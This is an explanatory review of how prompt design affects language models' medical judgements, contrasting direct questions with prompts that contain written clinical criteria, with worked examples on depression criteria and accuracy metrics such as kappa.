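# Direct questions or written clinical criteria: prompting language models for medical judgements

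## Two ways to ask a language model for a medical judgement

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then writes a reply to the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Clinicians and researchers have begun to prompt these models for medical judgements, such as whether a patient's words point to depression, which scan a head injury calls for, or which treatment suits a tumour at a given stage. The answer depends on the model, the patient's record and what else the prompt contains. There are two basic options for the rest of the prompt.

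A question-based prompt asks for the judgement directly, without clinical criteria, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A guideline-grounded prompt adds clinical criteria, which can be definitions, symptom indicators, a decision rule, or all three. A symptom indicator is a sign or phrase that the guideline either counts as evidence for a criterion or explicitly excludes. A decision rule, such as "at least five of nine symptoms", turns the criteria into a judgement.

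### One patient, two prompts

Suppose a man writes the following (the case is invented):

> I broke my ankle a month ago and I've been at home since. For the last three weeks I've slept about four hours a night, and it isn't the pain. I'm worn out all day, every day. I can't follow a film to the end. My brother keeps offering to bring the cards round and I keep telling him no. Nothing I used to like seems worth the bother. I feel guilty that my wife has to do everything while I'm ill. I wouldn't say I'm sad. I'm eating normally.

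The question-based prompt is this text plus one line:

> Is this person depressed? Answer yes or no.

The guideline-grounded prompt needs criteria, which for depression usually come from DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual. The version below follows the table of DSM-5 criteria in *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), published by SAMHSA, the US government's mental health and substance abuse agency.

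> Decide whether this text meets the symptom criterion for a major depressive episode. The nine symptoms are:
>
> 1. Depressed mood that the person reports or others notice.
> 2. Loss of interest or pleasure in nearly everything.
> 3. A clear change in appetite, or an unplanned weight change of more than 5 percent in a month.
> 4. Sleeping too little or too much.
> 5. Agitation or slowness that other people could see.
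> 6. Tiredness or low energy.
> 7. Feeling worthless, or excessive or misplaced guilt. Mere self-reproach and guilt about being ill do not count.
> 8. Trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding.
> 9. Recurrent thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts, or a suicide attempt. Fear of dying does not count.
>
> Except for 3 and 9, a symptom must be present most of the day, every day, for at least two weeks. Treat a symptom the text does not mention as absent. Answer yes if at least five symptoms are present in the same two weeks and one of them is 1 or 2. Otherwise answer no.

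Checked by hand against the list, the man has four symptoms: loss of interest, short sleep, tiredness and poor concentration. He denies sadness and eats normally. He feels guilty about being ill, but the manual excludes that kind of guilt, so the answer is no. Without the exclusion, he would have five symptoms, including loss of interest, and the answer would be yes.

A model that receives only the short question might well answer yes, which would be reasonable in the everyday sense of "depressed". The question doesn't specify which sense applies, how many symptoms are enough, or how to treat the guilt. The model makes these choices itself, and its reply usually doesn't show them.

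Even the long prompt covers only part of a diagnosis. Beyond the symptom count, the criteria SAMHSA lists require that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, that they not come from a drug or a medical illness such as an underactive thyroid, and that the person has never had a manic episode. A few lines from a patient rarely include enough information to check these requirements.

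The instruction about unmentioned symptoms is not in the manual. A clinician can ask about suicidal thoughts, but a model reading a fixed text cannot, so whoever writes the prompt has to decide how the model should treat symptoms the text doesn't mention. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), the prompt instructs the model to answer "No", with high confidence, for any symptom the interview leaves out. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, had models label depressive symptoms in Reddit posts as "unclear" when the post didn't mention them, and "absent" only when it gave evidence against them. The difference would matter for the man with the ankle. His text doesn't mention two symptoms (agitation or slowness, and thoughts of death), so his true count could be anywhere from four to six, on either side of the threshold.

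Guideline-grounded prompts in research rarely contain every part of the example. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) uses definitions of the nine symptoms but omits the counting rule, duration and impairment, because the task is to label single sentences rather than people. Symptom indicators are often first written as instructions for human annotators. The instructions in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) list expressions of emptiness or emotional pain as signs of depressed mood, and include indirect as well as open references to a death wish. By contrast, the prompt for *MedGUIDE* (2025), a set of multiple-choice treatment questions, contains a guideline's whole decision tree, which consists almost entirely of rules.

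A prompt that names a guideline without quoting it is still question-based, because the model must recall the recommendations and may recall an old edition or a garbled one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, advise clinicians to ask for drug options "per 2023 ADA and KDIGO guidelines" (the first covers diabetes, the second kidney disease), but their example prompt quotes neither document. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, a study of brain and head imaging, uses three kinds of prompt: some gave only the patient's story, some told the model to answer by a named guideline, and only the third kind supplied the criteria, by attaching the complete guideline as a PDF.

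When there are too many guidelines to attach, a system can use retrieval, in which software searches a store of guideline text and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. In the retrieval condition of *MedGuideX* (2026), for example, the search query comes from case details such as the patient's information or the emergency department's notes.

### What a longer prompt adds

The long prompt about the man's ankle differs from the short one in its clinical content. Longer prompts often also add a procedure (steps for the model to follow) and room to reason before the answer. Each of these three can help or hurt on its own, so a comparison of a short prompt with a long one is weak evidence about the effect of criteria unless the other two stay fixed.

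*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) compares two prompts that differ almost only in content. The simple prompt tells the model to tag disease names in biomedical text, and the longer one gives nearly the same instruction followed by the annotation guidelines that people had used for the job. The prompt in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) supplies a guideline but also requires the model to work in sequential steps, assess a single variable or threshold in each, and finish with either one conclusion from the guideline or a statement that the guideline does not apply. If a model does better with that prompt than with a bare question, the improvement could come from the guideline or from the steps. Giving a model the steps without the guideline could help separate the two effects.

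Models are usually given room to reason through chain-of-thought, written reasoning that the model produces before it answers. Asking for it takes a single line and no medical knowledge. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify cases where missing information leaves a clinical score undecided. It presented the same cases in three ways: asking for the verdict alone, asking for reasoning first, and asking for reasoning with a reminder to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure. On the undecidable cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 11% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 57% when it reasoned first. The request for reasoning contained no criteria, so if a study had added both the request and a guideline at once, the gain could easily have been credited to the guideline.

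Reasoning does not always help, though. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), 82 of 95 models did worse on clinical text tasks when they reasoned first, and the other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. Stronger models lost less. Chen found the reverse on depression severity, where chain-of-thought beat the direct question in five of six pairings of model and dataset. The likely reason is specific to that task. When asked directly, the models rated many posts as too severe, and reasoning lowered the ratings of the two larger models. It would be unwise to apply either result to another task without checking. Many recent models can also do hidden reasoning before they reply, regardless of the prompt. Chen switched that feature off because otherwise the "direct" condition would have included reasoning too.

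Several of the most relevant studies change more than the criteria. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, gave ten models the transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and had them rate 100 symptoms, with and without the written definitions from a German rating manual. With the definitions, average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.61, while the two best models rose from 0.70 to 0.72. But the models given definitions went through each transcript ten times, with ten definitions at a time, so the content of the prompt and the organisation of the work changed together. The definitions may have had no effect, or they may have helped while the repeated passes hurt, or the reverse. With only three interviews, differences this small could also be noise.

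Lin, Rasool and colleagues (2025), in *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification*, compared chatbot diagnoses with and without a clinical scale. The chatbot gave the diagnosis itself when it had no scale, but when it had one, it rated the items and the researchers then applied the scale's cut-off. Adding the scale therefore changed the information the model received, the task it performed, and who made the final diagnosis.

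Two studies have tried to separate these factors. Chen compared chain-of-thought with criteria extraction, in which the model marks each criterion as present, absent or unclear and a separate rule assigns the label. Chen notes that the two conditions "differ in three ways at once": what the model reasons about, the format of its output, and whether the model or the rule assigns the label. Chen therefore added a version in which the model reasons through the nine symptoms one at a time and then chooses the label itself. This made no significant difference to the two larger models' agreement with the dataset's labels, but the smallest model's agreement improved.

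Outside medicine, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) tested two models on marking passages of text. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered the performance of both, whereas forbidding them to explain their annotations had no substantial effect. Written criteria may still add little to a judgement about depression, because its symptoms are described in many textbooks and web pages, whereas a model can learn the private conventions of an annotation project only from the guidelines.

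### Scoring the answers

Researchers score a model by comparing its judgements with a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. The systematic review *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* found several kinds, including the final diagnosis in the patient's record, an answer that the writer of the case fixed in advance, and the opinion of experienced specialists. Lenz and colleagues used three senior psychiatrists, who reviewed each interview separately and then talked until they agreed on every item. This took about three hours per interview.

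The choice of answer key can favour one type of prompt. If the correct answers come from a guideline's decision tree, as in *MedGUIDE*, a prompt that contains the tree gives the model the logic behind those answers. A high score on such a test shows guideline concordance, meaning agreement with the guideline's recommendations, which may not lead to the best outcome for the patient.

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model's answer matches the reference standard. It is the easiest figure to understand and the easiest to misread, because it depends so heavily on how common the condition is. Three other measures look at the errors more closely:

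- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly identifies.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears.
- F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low.

The depression interviews that Lin and colleagues used show why accuracy should be reported with these other measures. The dataset has 56 patients with depression or related conditions and 133 controls. A program that answers "no" for everyone is right in 133 of 189 cases, an accuracy of 70.4%. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity and F1 are zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked for a direct diagnosis, reached an accuracy of 70.9% and an F1 of 8%, which together imply that it found roughly two or three of the 56 patients.

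A model that performs well overall can also make more errors of one kind than another. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, questioned models about a dental treatment that tries to keep the living tissue inside a tooth. The models' answers were stable over the short term, but even among models that agreed closely with the guidelines, some leaned towards false alarms and others towards misses. Telling a model to answer as a dental professional changed the balance between these errors, sometimes for the worse.

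Run-to-run consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same prompt and case. It can fall below 100% because most models choose their words partly at random. Consistency is separate from correctness. A program that always says "no" is perfectly consistent but useless, because it misses every patient who has the condition. Liu and colleagues make a related point about self-consistency prompting, in which a clinician submits one prompt three to five times and takes the majority answer. This evens out random variation, but they warn of "consistent but incorrect outputs".

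Like accuracy, plain agreement between two runs is misleading when nearly every answer is "no", because the runs will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose a model judges 100 cases twice. It answers "yes" both times in 15 cases and "no" both times in 75, and its answer changes in the remaining 10, five in each direction.

| | Second run: yes | Second run: no | Total |
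|---|---|---|---|
| First run: yes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First run: no | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The observed agreement is (15 + 75) / 100 = 0.90. Each run says yes in 20% of cases and no in 80%, so two unrelated runs with the same habits would agree on yes in 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of cases and on no in 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, or 0.68 in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

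kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates. If the two runs still disagree in 10 cases but both return no in the other 90, raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.905 and kappa falls slightly below zero. If both runs return no every time, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is therefore best read alongside the raw counts.

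Where the answers form a scale, such as minimum, mild, moderate and severe, weighted kappa penalises large errors more than small ones. Chen uses the quadratic form, which weights each error by its squared distance, so rating a severe post as minimum, three steps away, counts nine times as much as rating it moderate. Chen applies the statistic to a different pair, the model's labels and the reference standard. Used that way, it detects the strategy of giving every post the most common label, which on one of the two datasets yields an accuracy of 0.727 but a weighted kappa of exactly zero.

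Researchers cannot tell from these numbers why a model answered as it did. Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the supplied criteria and the patient's record rather than on the model's prior associations. A model might answer no for the man with the ankle because it applied the exclusion for guilt about illness, or because people who write "I wouldn't say I'm sad" mostly do not have depression in the texts it learned from. The answer gets the same accuracy score in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the input and ask again. If the researcher deletes the exclusion from the prompt, a grounded answer changes from no to yes, while an answer based on association probably stays no.

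### Three views

There are three main views on how to get a medical judgement from a model. One is to put the criteria in the prompt, as *MedGUIDE* does, so that the model can follow a written rule instead of recalling it. Another is to ask directly, on the grounds that a capable model already knows the published criteria and that pages of extra text may confuse it. The third is to have the model extract the facts from the record and have a rule executor, which is ordinary program code, apply the guideline's decision rule, as *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does.

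## The case for putting the criteria in the prompt

Whether a patient with a temperature of 37.9°C has a fever depends on the threshold. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) set it at 38°C for the doctors and language model reading emergency reports from a Dutch hospital. A patient's own feeling of fever also counted. Vomiting did not count as nausea. If a report was doubtful about pain at McBurney's point, a spot on the lower right of the abdomen that is often sore in appendicitis, the answer was no.

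Another team could reasonably have counted doubtful pain as a yes. Medical knowledge doesn't settle how to count it, so a model that hasn't seen the rule has to guess. This is the main argument for guideline-grounded prompts. If "symptom present" means "present according to this definition", then the definition is part of the question, and leaving it out makes the question vaguer than the one the researcher or clinician wants answered.

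Human experts have the same difficulty. Kim, Kim and Aizawa note in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) that even annotators who know the subject well disagree about borderline cases and about where a term begins and ends. Annotation projects therefore write guidelines and train newcomers on a few documents with known answers. A model probably needs at least as much guidance.

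Clinicians can also read written criteria, argue about them and edit them when the guideline changes, which they can't do with what the model absorbed in training. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* describes a separate guideline-based prompt for each warning sign that a headache may have a dangerous cause.

### Annotation with and without the guidelines

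The cleanest tests come from biomedical annotation, where the model marks terms such as diseases and chemicals in a text. Kim and colleagues used three collections of research abstracts for which human annotators had produced guidelines and correct answers. Their minimal prompt contained a short instruction, the types of term to mark and the output format. The other prompt added the human guidelines, lightly reformatted. They scored 100 abstracts from each collection and counted an answer as right only if the model marked exactly the right words and gave them the right type.

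The table shows F1 with the minimal prompt and then with the guidelines.

| Collection | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

All nine scores rose, but those on NCBI Disease rose far more than the rest. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores under the minimal prompt to unfamiliar conventions rather than missing knowledge, and the differences between the collections fit that explanation. BC5CDR covers only chemicals and diseases, two categories that any model can recognise. NCBI Disease sorts disease names into four types of its own, which nobody could work out from a knowledge of genetics. In the sentence "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease", the first two words are a specific disease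 and the last three are a disease class. A disease name that describes another noun is a modifier.

Kim and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning, which helps separate the effect of the guidelines from that of extra reasoning. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting scored 0.40 with the minimal prompt. More reasoning alone raised this to 0.46, the guidelines alone raised it to 0.69, and the two together raised it to 0.73. So most of GPT-5's gain there came from the guidelines. On BC5CDR, where the categories are ordinary, more reasoning alone raised the score from 0.72 to 0.80, and the guidelines alone raised it to 0.78.

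A model has to be capable enough to use the guidelines. In a pilot with small models that run on local hardware, the guidelines lowered the F1 of Llama3-8B from 0.101 to 0.067 and made almost no difference to Gemma3-12B. Gemma3-27B improved slightly, from 0.214 to 0.256.

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* reports an earlier experiment on the same disease collection. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.46 when the prompt included the guidelines. Most of the improvement was in precision, which rose from 0.38 to 0.57, while recall (another name for sensitivity) rose only from 0.35 to 0.39. Under looser scoring, which ignored the type of disease and accepted any overlap with the right words, GPT-4o already had an F1 of 0.74 without the guidelines, and they added just 0.04. The model could already find diseases well enough, so the guidelines mostly helped it mark the exact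 words and assign the disease types used in this project.

Even with the guidelines, GPT-4o missed many terms, partly because some of the project's conventions came from outside them. The annotators had based their definition of a disease on two standard medical catalogues. One lists "adenomatous polyposis coli" as a disease, but the term is better known as the name of a gene, and GPT-4o tended to skip it. The same catalogue abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as DM because MD already stood for muscular dystrophy, whereas GPT-4o associated the condition with MD.

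Human annotators learn such things in training. To give the model something similar, the researchers had GPT-4o compare its annotations of five abstracts with the correct answers and revise the guidelines accordingly. F1 rose to 0.50 with GPT-4o's revisions and to 0.58 with a human expert's. Kim and colleagues tried automatic revision with newer models and usually gained only 0.01 to 0.03. A guideline that works for trained people may therefore need rewriting before it works in a prompt, and the rewriting still seems to benefit from a person's help.

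*Efficient medical NER with limited data* (2025) tested whether guidelines still help models find terms of a given type (named entity recognition, or NER) when the prompt already contains worked examples. It combined examples with guidelines of varying complexity in eight prompt patterns, and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b with three medical collections. Adding detailed guidelines to the examples improved recall and F1 "in most cases". Examples evidently don't always convey everything in the guidelines, although the exceptions matter when choosing a prompt for a particular task.

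All of these experiments measure how well a model reproduces a project's conventions, and marking the right three words in an abstract is very different from judging a patient.

### Official rules in radiology

Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports*, tested models on a task closer to clinical work. O-RADS grades masses in or near the ovary by features such as solid parts, an irregular outline and blood flow, and each grade comes with advice on what to do next. The team gave eight recent models the written ultrasound reports of 310 women with 390 masses, after removing the original doctors' grades. Two specialists graded every mass from the reports, and a third, more senior specialist settled their disagreements.

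Both prompts included two worked examples and descriptions of common ultrasound features, but only one contained the full official O-RADS guideline, with its definitions and scoring rules. The comparison therefore measures what the guideline adds to a prompt that already gives some guidance, rather than to a bare question.

Adding the rules to the prompt improved every model's accuracy. Scores ranged from 65.6% to 92.8% without the rules and from 82.6% to 95.9% with them. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 91.3% to 95.9%, misgrading 16 masses instead of 34. The grades in the original reports matched the specialists' grades 87.7% of the time, and seven of the eight models exceeded that with the rules in the prompt.

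The rules also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from about 27 percentage points to about 13. That matters for a hospital that can't choose freely among models, perhaps because patient records must stay on its own computers. Without the rules, the models differed most on grade 3, where accuracy ranged from 34.4% to 86.9%. Some models still had trouble with the middle grades when given the rules.

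These results are some of the best evidence for putting guidelines in the prompt, because the task is real, the models are recent and the added text is an official clinical document. But GPT-5.5 reached 92.8% without the rules, which would be hard without already knowing O-RADS, so the results don't show that the models lacked that knowledge. The specialists also graded the masses by the same O-RADS definitions, which gave the prompt with the rules an advantage. Adding guidelines doesn't always help, either. In the psychiatric interviews that Lenz and colleagues used, adding the rating manual's definitions slightly lowered the models' average accuracy.

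### Which part of the text does the work?

Some parts of a guideline matter more than others, and a definition alone may not be enough even for people. Anaesthetists use the physical status classes of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) to grade how ill a patient is before surgery. In *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class*, Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues (2020) report that clinicians agree poorly on the class when they have only the definitions, although the classes have been widely used for more than 50 years. The society approved examples for each class in 2014, and Abouleish and colleagues added more for their own hospital. Their evidence is about clinicians, but it suggests that a prompt containing only the ASA definitions would leave a model with much the same uncertainty.

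Schipper and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to extract 16 signs and symptoms from the reports of patients with acute abdominal pain. On 236 reports, a longer prompt raised average sensitivity from 0.810 to 0.859 and accuracy from 0.910 to 0.929. Two emergency doctors reached accuracies of 0.961 and 0.951 on the same reports.

The shorter prompt already contained the annotation rules that the doctors had received, including the threshold for fever and the instruction about vomiting, so this was not a test with and without criteria. The longer prompt added whatever had helped on a separate set of 100 reports. Depending on the symptom, that could be a list of abbreviations and synonyms, a further exclusion, or a line telling the model that it was a specialist in extracting medical information.

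The team also tried a basic prompt on those 100 reports, with only the question and the permitted answers. Comparing this prompt with the one containing the rules comes closer to testing the effect of criteria. The table gives accuracy for six of the signs.

| Sign or symptom | Question only | With the doctors' rules | With further additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Pain at McBurney's point | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
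| Where the pain began | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Pattern of pain | 0.77 | no rule | 0.90 |
| Fever | 0.85 | 0.86 | nothing helped |
| Loss of appetite | 0.97 | no rule | nothing helped |

The rules helped modestly. The model at first missed a third of the patients with nausea, and the rule that vomiting is not nausea didn't fix this, because the problem was vocabulary. The large gain came from adding to the prompt that Dutch doctors write "N+" for nausea and "N−" for its absence. For the pattern of pain, the most useful addition was a new criterion to ignore words such as "sudden" and "stabbing", which don't describe a pattern. This alone raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.87.

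For five of the 16 signs, no addition beat the shorter prompt. Telling the model that it was a specialist lowered its accuracy on whether the pain had moved to the lower right abdomen from 0.91 to 0.74, and explaining fever lowered its accuracy on that symptom from 0.85 to 0.79. A team that automatically adds text for every symptom may end up with a worse prompt than one that tests each addition.

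The improvements also helped predict appendicitis. The team fed the extracted symptoms into a separate statistical model and measured how often it would rank a randomly chosen patient with appendicitis above one without. The figure was 0.871 with symptoms from the shorter prompt and 0.911 with symptoms from the longer one, compared with 0.917 and 0.924 when the two doctors supplied them. This part of the test covered only 68 patients.

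*Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a much stronger model. GPT-5.4 sorted a German stroke registry's short free-text notes about complications into 89 categories. A revised prompt raised F1 from 88.9% to 92.4%. Recall rose from 83.3% to 92.9%, while precision fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. The 1,000 notes had 1,787 correct labels, so the revised prompt produced roughly 170 more correct labels and about 70 more wrong ones.

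Both prompts contained the full tree of categories. The revision added a dictionary of the registry's abbreviations, rules about what the model could infer from a note, and guidance on how specific a label should be. Because it added all three at once, the result doesn't show which of them helped. The inference rules could plausibly explain the change in the balance of errors, since a model that is allowed to infer should produce more labels, both right and wrong.

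The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers refined the prompt on the same 1,000 notes they used to measure it. The clinicians who prepared the answer key could see labels from a GPT model as they worked. The revised prompt scored 88.3% against the first version of that key. Asperger and colleagues later tested the revised prompt on 300 new notes, where it scored 96.5%, but they did not run the original prompt on those notes. The new test supports the finished system but does not show how much the revision contributed.

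#### Full guidelines or a summary

A model can condense long guidelines, but the summary may work less well than the full text. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026) compared the two for extracting social determinants of health, which are facts about a patient's life such as work, housing and tobacco use. F1 was 0.806 with the full annotation guidelines and 0.744 with a model-written summary.

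The comparison used only 30 notes, so the exact difference deserves little weight, but the results by category are informative. The summary did as well as the full text for alcohol (0.844 against 0.838) but worse for employment (0.630 against 0.747) and living situation (0.625 against 0.824). Dogan and colleagues explain that the summary gave one general definition of "status", as current, past or none, whereas the full guidelines treat employment status differently from all the others. The summary left out this exception and kept a definition that a model could have guessed.

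Summaries in general are likely to leave out exclusions and special cases, because these look like minor details. But if a model's training already covers the general idea, as GPT-4o's did for diseases, those details are the part worth including. A short prompt that kept the exceptions and cut the general explanation might do better than an ordinary summary of the same length, though Dogan and colleagues did not test one.

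Adding worked examples helped more than choosing between the full guidelines and a summary. In a version that asked about each topic separately, adding 50 annotated examples to the full guidelines raised F1 from 0.786 to 0.881. With 100 examples, F1 fell to 0.756, lower than with none. Each score comes from only 30 notes.

#### Guidelines made from examples

Many tasks have no detailed guideline. Hsu, Ugbala and colleagues, in *Synthesized annotation guidelines are knowledge-lite boosters for clinical information extraction*, call writing one "both labor- and knowledge-intensive" and propose synthesised guidelines instead. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, tested a version of this idea on depression.

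The task was to decide whether a sentence from Reddit gives first-person evidence of any of 21 symptoms from the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. For each symptom, the researchers showed a fairly large model, Gemma 3 27B, up to 15 sentences that counted as evidence and as many that did not. The model then wrote a short guideline with a central question, patterns that do and don't count, typical words and difficult cases. Eight smaller models used these guidelines to judge new sentences.

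The baseline prompt already contained the symptom's name and official definition, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding symptom indicators. Adding them gave the best result for six of the eight models. Gemma 3 4B gained the most, with its F1 score (weighted by how common each symptom was) rising from 0.267 to 0.389. The indicators made essentially no difference for the other two models.

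The gains varied widely by symptom. For Gemma 3 4B, F1 rose from 0.154 to 0.508 on loss of pleasure and from 0.222 to 0.500 on difficulty concentrating, but stayed at zero on loss of energy. The guideline for loss of energy relied on words such as "tired" and "drained", which fit the separate symptom of tiredness equally well, and the score for tiredness itself fell from 0.462 to 0.353. Indicators are of little use when they don't distinguish a symptom from similar ones. The figures for individual symptoms are rough because the test contained only 122 positive labels in all, and many symptoms had very few positive sentences.

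All eight models did worse with the raw labelled sentences as examples in the prompt than with the definition alone, and Gemma 3 4B reported symptoms almost everywhere. This appears to contradict what Dogan and colleagues found, but their best results came from larger reasoning models. The small Llama-3.1-8B they tested sometimes extracted facts from the examples instead of from the patient's note. A small model may be better at following a written rule than at inferring one from thirty sentences.

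Bao and colleagues then applied the same guidelines to a second collection of Reddit posts, labelled by other researchers. For depression, Gemma 3 4B's average F1 was 0.598 with the induced guidelines and 0.594 with the definitions alone, so the guidelines' large advantage had almost disappeared. One explanation is that the guidelines had captured how the first annotators applied the label more than how people generally express depression. This fits the argument for written criteria, that a label means what its definition specifies. It also means that a guideline tuned to one set of labels can raise the score on those labels without making the model better at recognising depression elsewhere.

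### Steps without criteria

Some studies that appear to support written criteria mainly tested a procedure. In *Prompting is All You Need*, Dymm and Goldenholz (2026) gave five models three newly written stroke cases and asked whether each patient should receive thrombolytics, drugs that dissolve blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. One prompt was only the question "Should this patient be offered thrombolytics?" The other led the model through five steps: extract the relevant information, work out the timing, check for contraindications (reasons not to give the drug), explain the decision, and discuss risks and benefits.

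With the five steps, adherence to the guideline rose from 83.3% to 100% for GPT-4o and o3 combined, and unsafe recommendations fell from 16.7% to zero. The two models gave only six answers, one for each of three cases, so each change probably reflects a single answer. Two Llama models improved at recognising risks, but their adherence stayed at 66.7%, and a third of their recommendations were still unsafe.

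As Dymm and Goldenholz describe them, the steps tell the model what to consider but don't supply the clinical content, so an instruction to check for contraindications helps only if the model has already learned what they are. Dubey and Wee (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group Status Extraction*, report a comparable result from a task that involved searching cancer notes for a score of how well a patient manages daily life. A simple prompt was 86% accurate, while chain-of-thought and a double-filtering prompt both reached 94%. Here too, the researchers changed how the model was told to work rather than how the score was defined.

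The largest improvement in the stroke study was in how often the models correctly reported the guideline's own grades for its recommendations. GPT-4o and o3 went from 0% with a bare question to 100% with a prompt that led them through the decision, apparently recalling the grades from memory. The bare question hadn't asked for a grade, so the 0% is weak evidence of what the models knew.

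## The case for asking directly, and whether the model already knows the criteria

If GPT-4o and o3 can recall a stroke guideline's grades, copying them into the prompt looks redundant. Most major guidelines are public, and textbooks, review articles and exam questions repeat them, so a strong model has probably learned the important ones. GPT-5.5, for example, seems to have learned O-RADS.

Extra text in the prompt can also make a model's judgements worse, as the explanation of fever did for the Dutch emergency reports. A guideline for the wrong condition may do more harm.

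Written criteria could also turn a judgement into a checklist. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most guidelines cover fairly common conditions and routine situations, because rare diseases and very complex cases often lack the evidence to support a guideline. A prompt that allows only the guideline's categories could therefore lead to a poor judgement about an unusual patient.

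Supplying written criteria also takes work. Tan and colleagues collected 3,418 guidelines published since 2015, containing 32,155 recommendations, and some guidelines, such as the American advice on flu vaccines, are updated every season. Someone has to choose the right text, copy it and keep it current. Even careful people leave things out. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a set of medical calculation questions, compares a prompt without the formula with one that supplies the full specification. The researchers discovered only at the end, while reading GPT-5.2's errors, that they had forgotten to include guidance on converting units.

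Most of this case depends on the model's knowledge. Leaving out the criteria saves effort only if the model can do without them.

### Guideline questions without the guideline

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) asked models more than 20,000 questions without giving them any supporting text. GPT-4o had written the questions and the answer key from three kinds of source. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Wang and Chen summarised the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as 90% on structured guideline recommendations and 60–70% on everything else.

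Scores varied by type of source. On recommendations from the American Heart Association, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored 94.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 97.0% and DeepSeek-v3 91.9%. Wang and Chen write that GPT-5 also did very well there but give no number. On narrative guidance, running prose from insurers and professional societies, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.3%. On Cochrane systematic reviews, which pool the research on a clinical question, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3% and GPT-5 scored 67.8%.

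The heart score is the main support for the claim that models know the guidelines, but it is weak. The models judged whether evidence supported each recommendation, and the answer was probably "yes" nearly every time, so a program that always answered "yes" would score close to 100%. All 158 of GPT-4o-mini's errors were on items where the answer key had "yes". The agreement between Claude and DeepSeek is consistent with this. They gave the same answer 92.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25. If the key were "yes" throughout, their accuracies would mean that they answered "yes" 97.0% and 91.9% of the time, and two models answering independently at those rates would agree on about 89.4% of items. Kappa would then be (0.920 − 0.894) / (1 − 0.894) ≈ 0.25, which matches the reported figure.

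The errors suggest some real knowledge. Of GPT-4o-mini's 158 errors, 115 were on recommendations that the association grades as weak, and only three were on those with the best evidence.

The narrative score may be too low because some of the questions make little sense without their source text. GPT-4o wrote each question from a fragment of about 2,000 characters. One example asks whether an intervention is acceptable because it does little harm, without naming the intervention. The answer key had "yes" for 83% of the narrative questions, and 64% of GPT-4o-mini's errors were answers of "no evidence" where the key had "yes".

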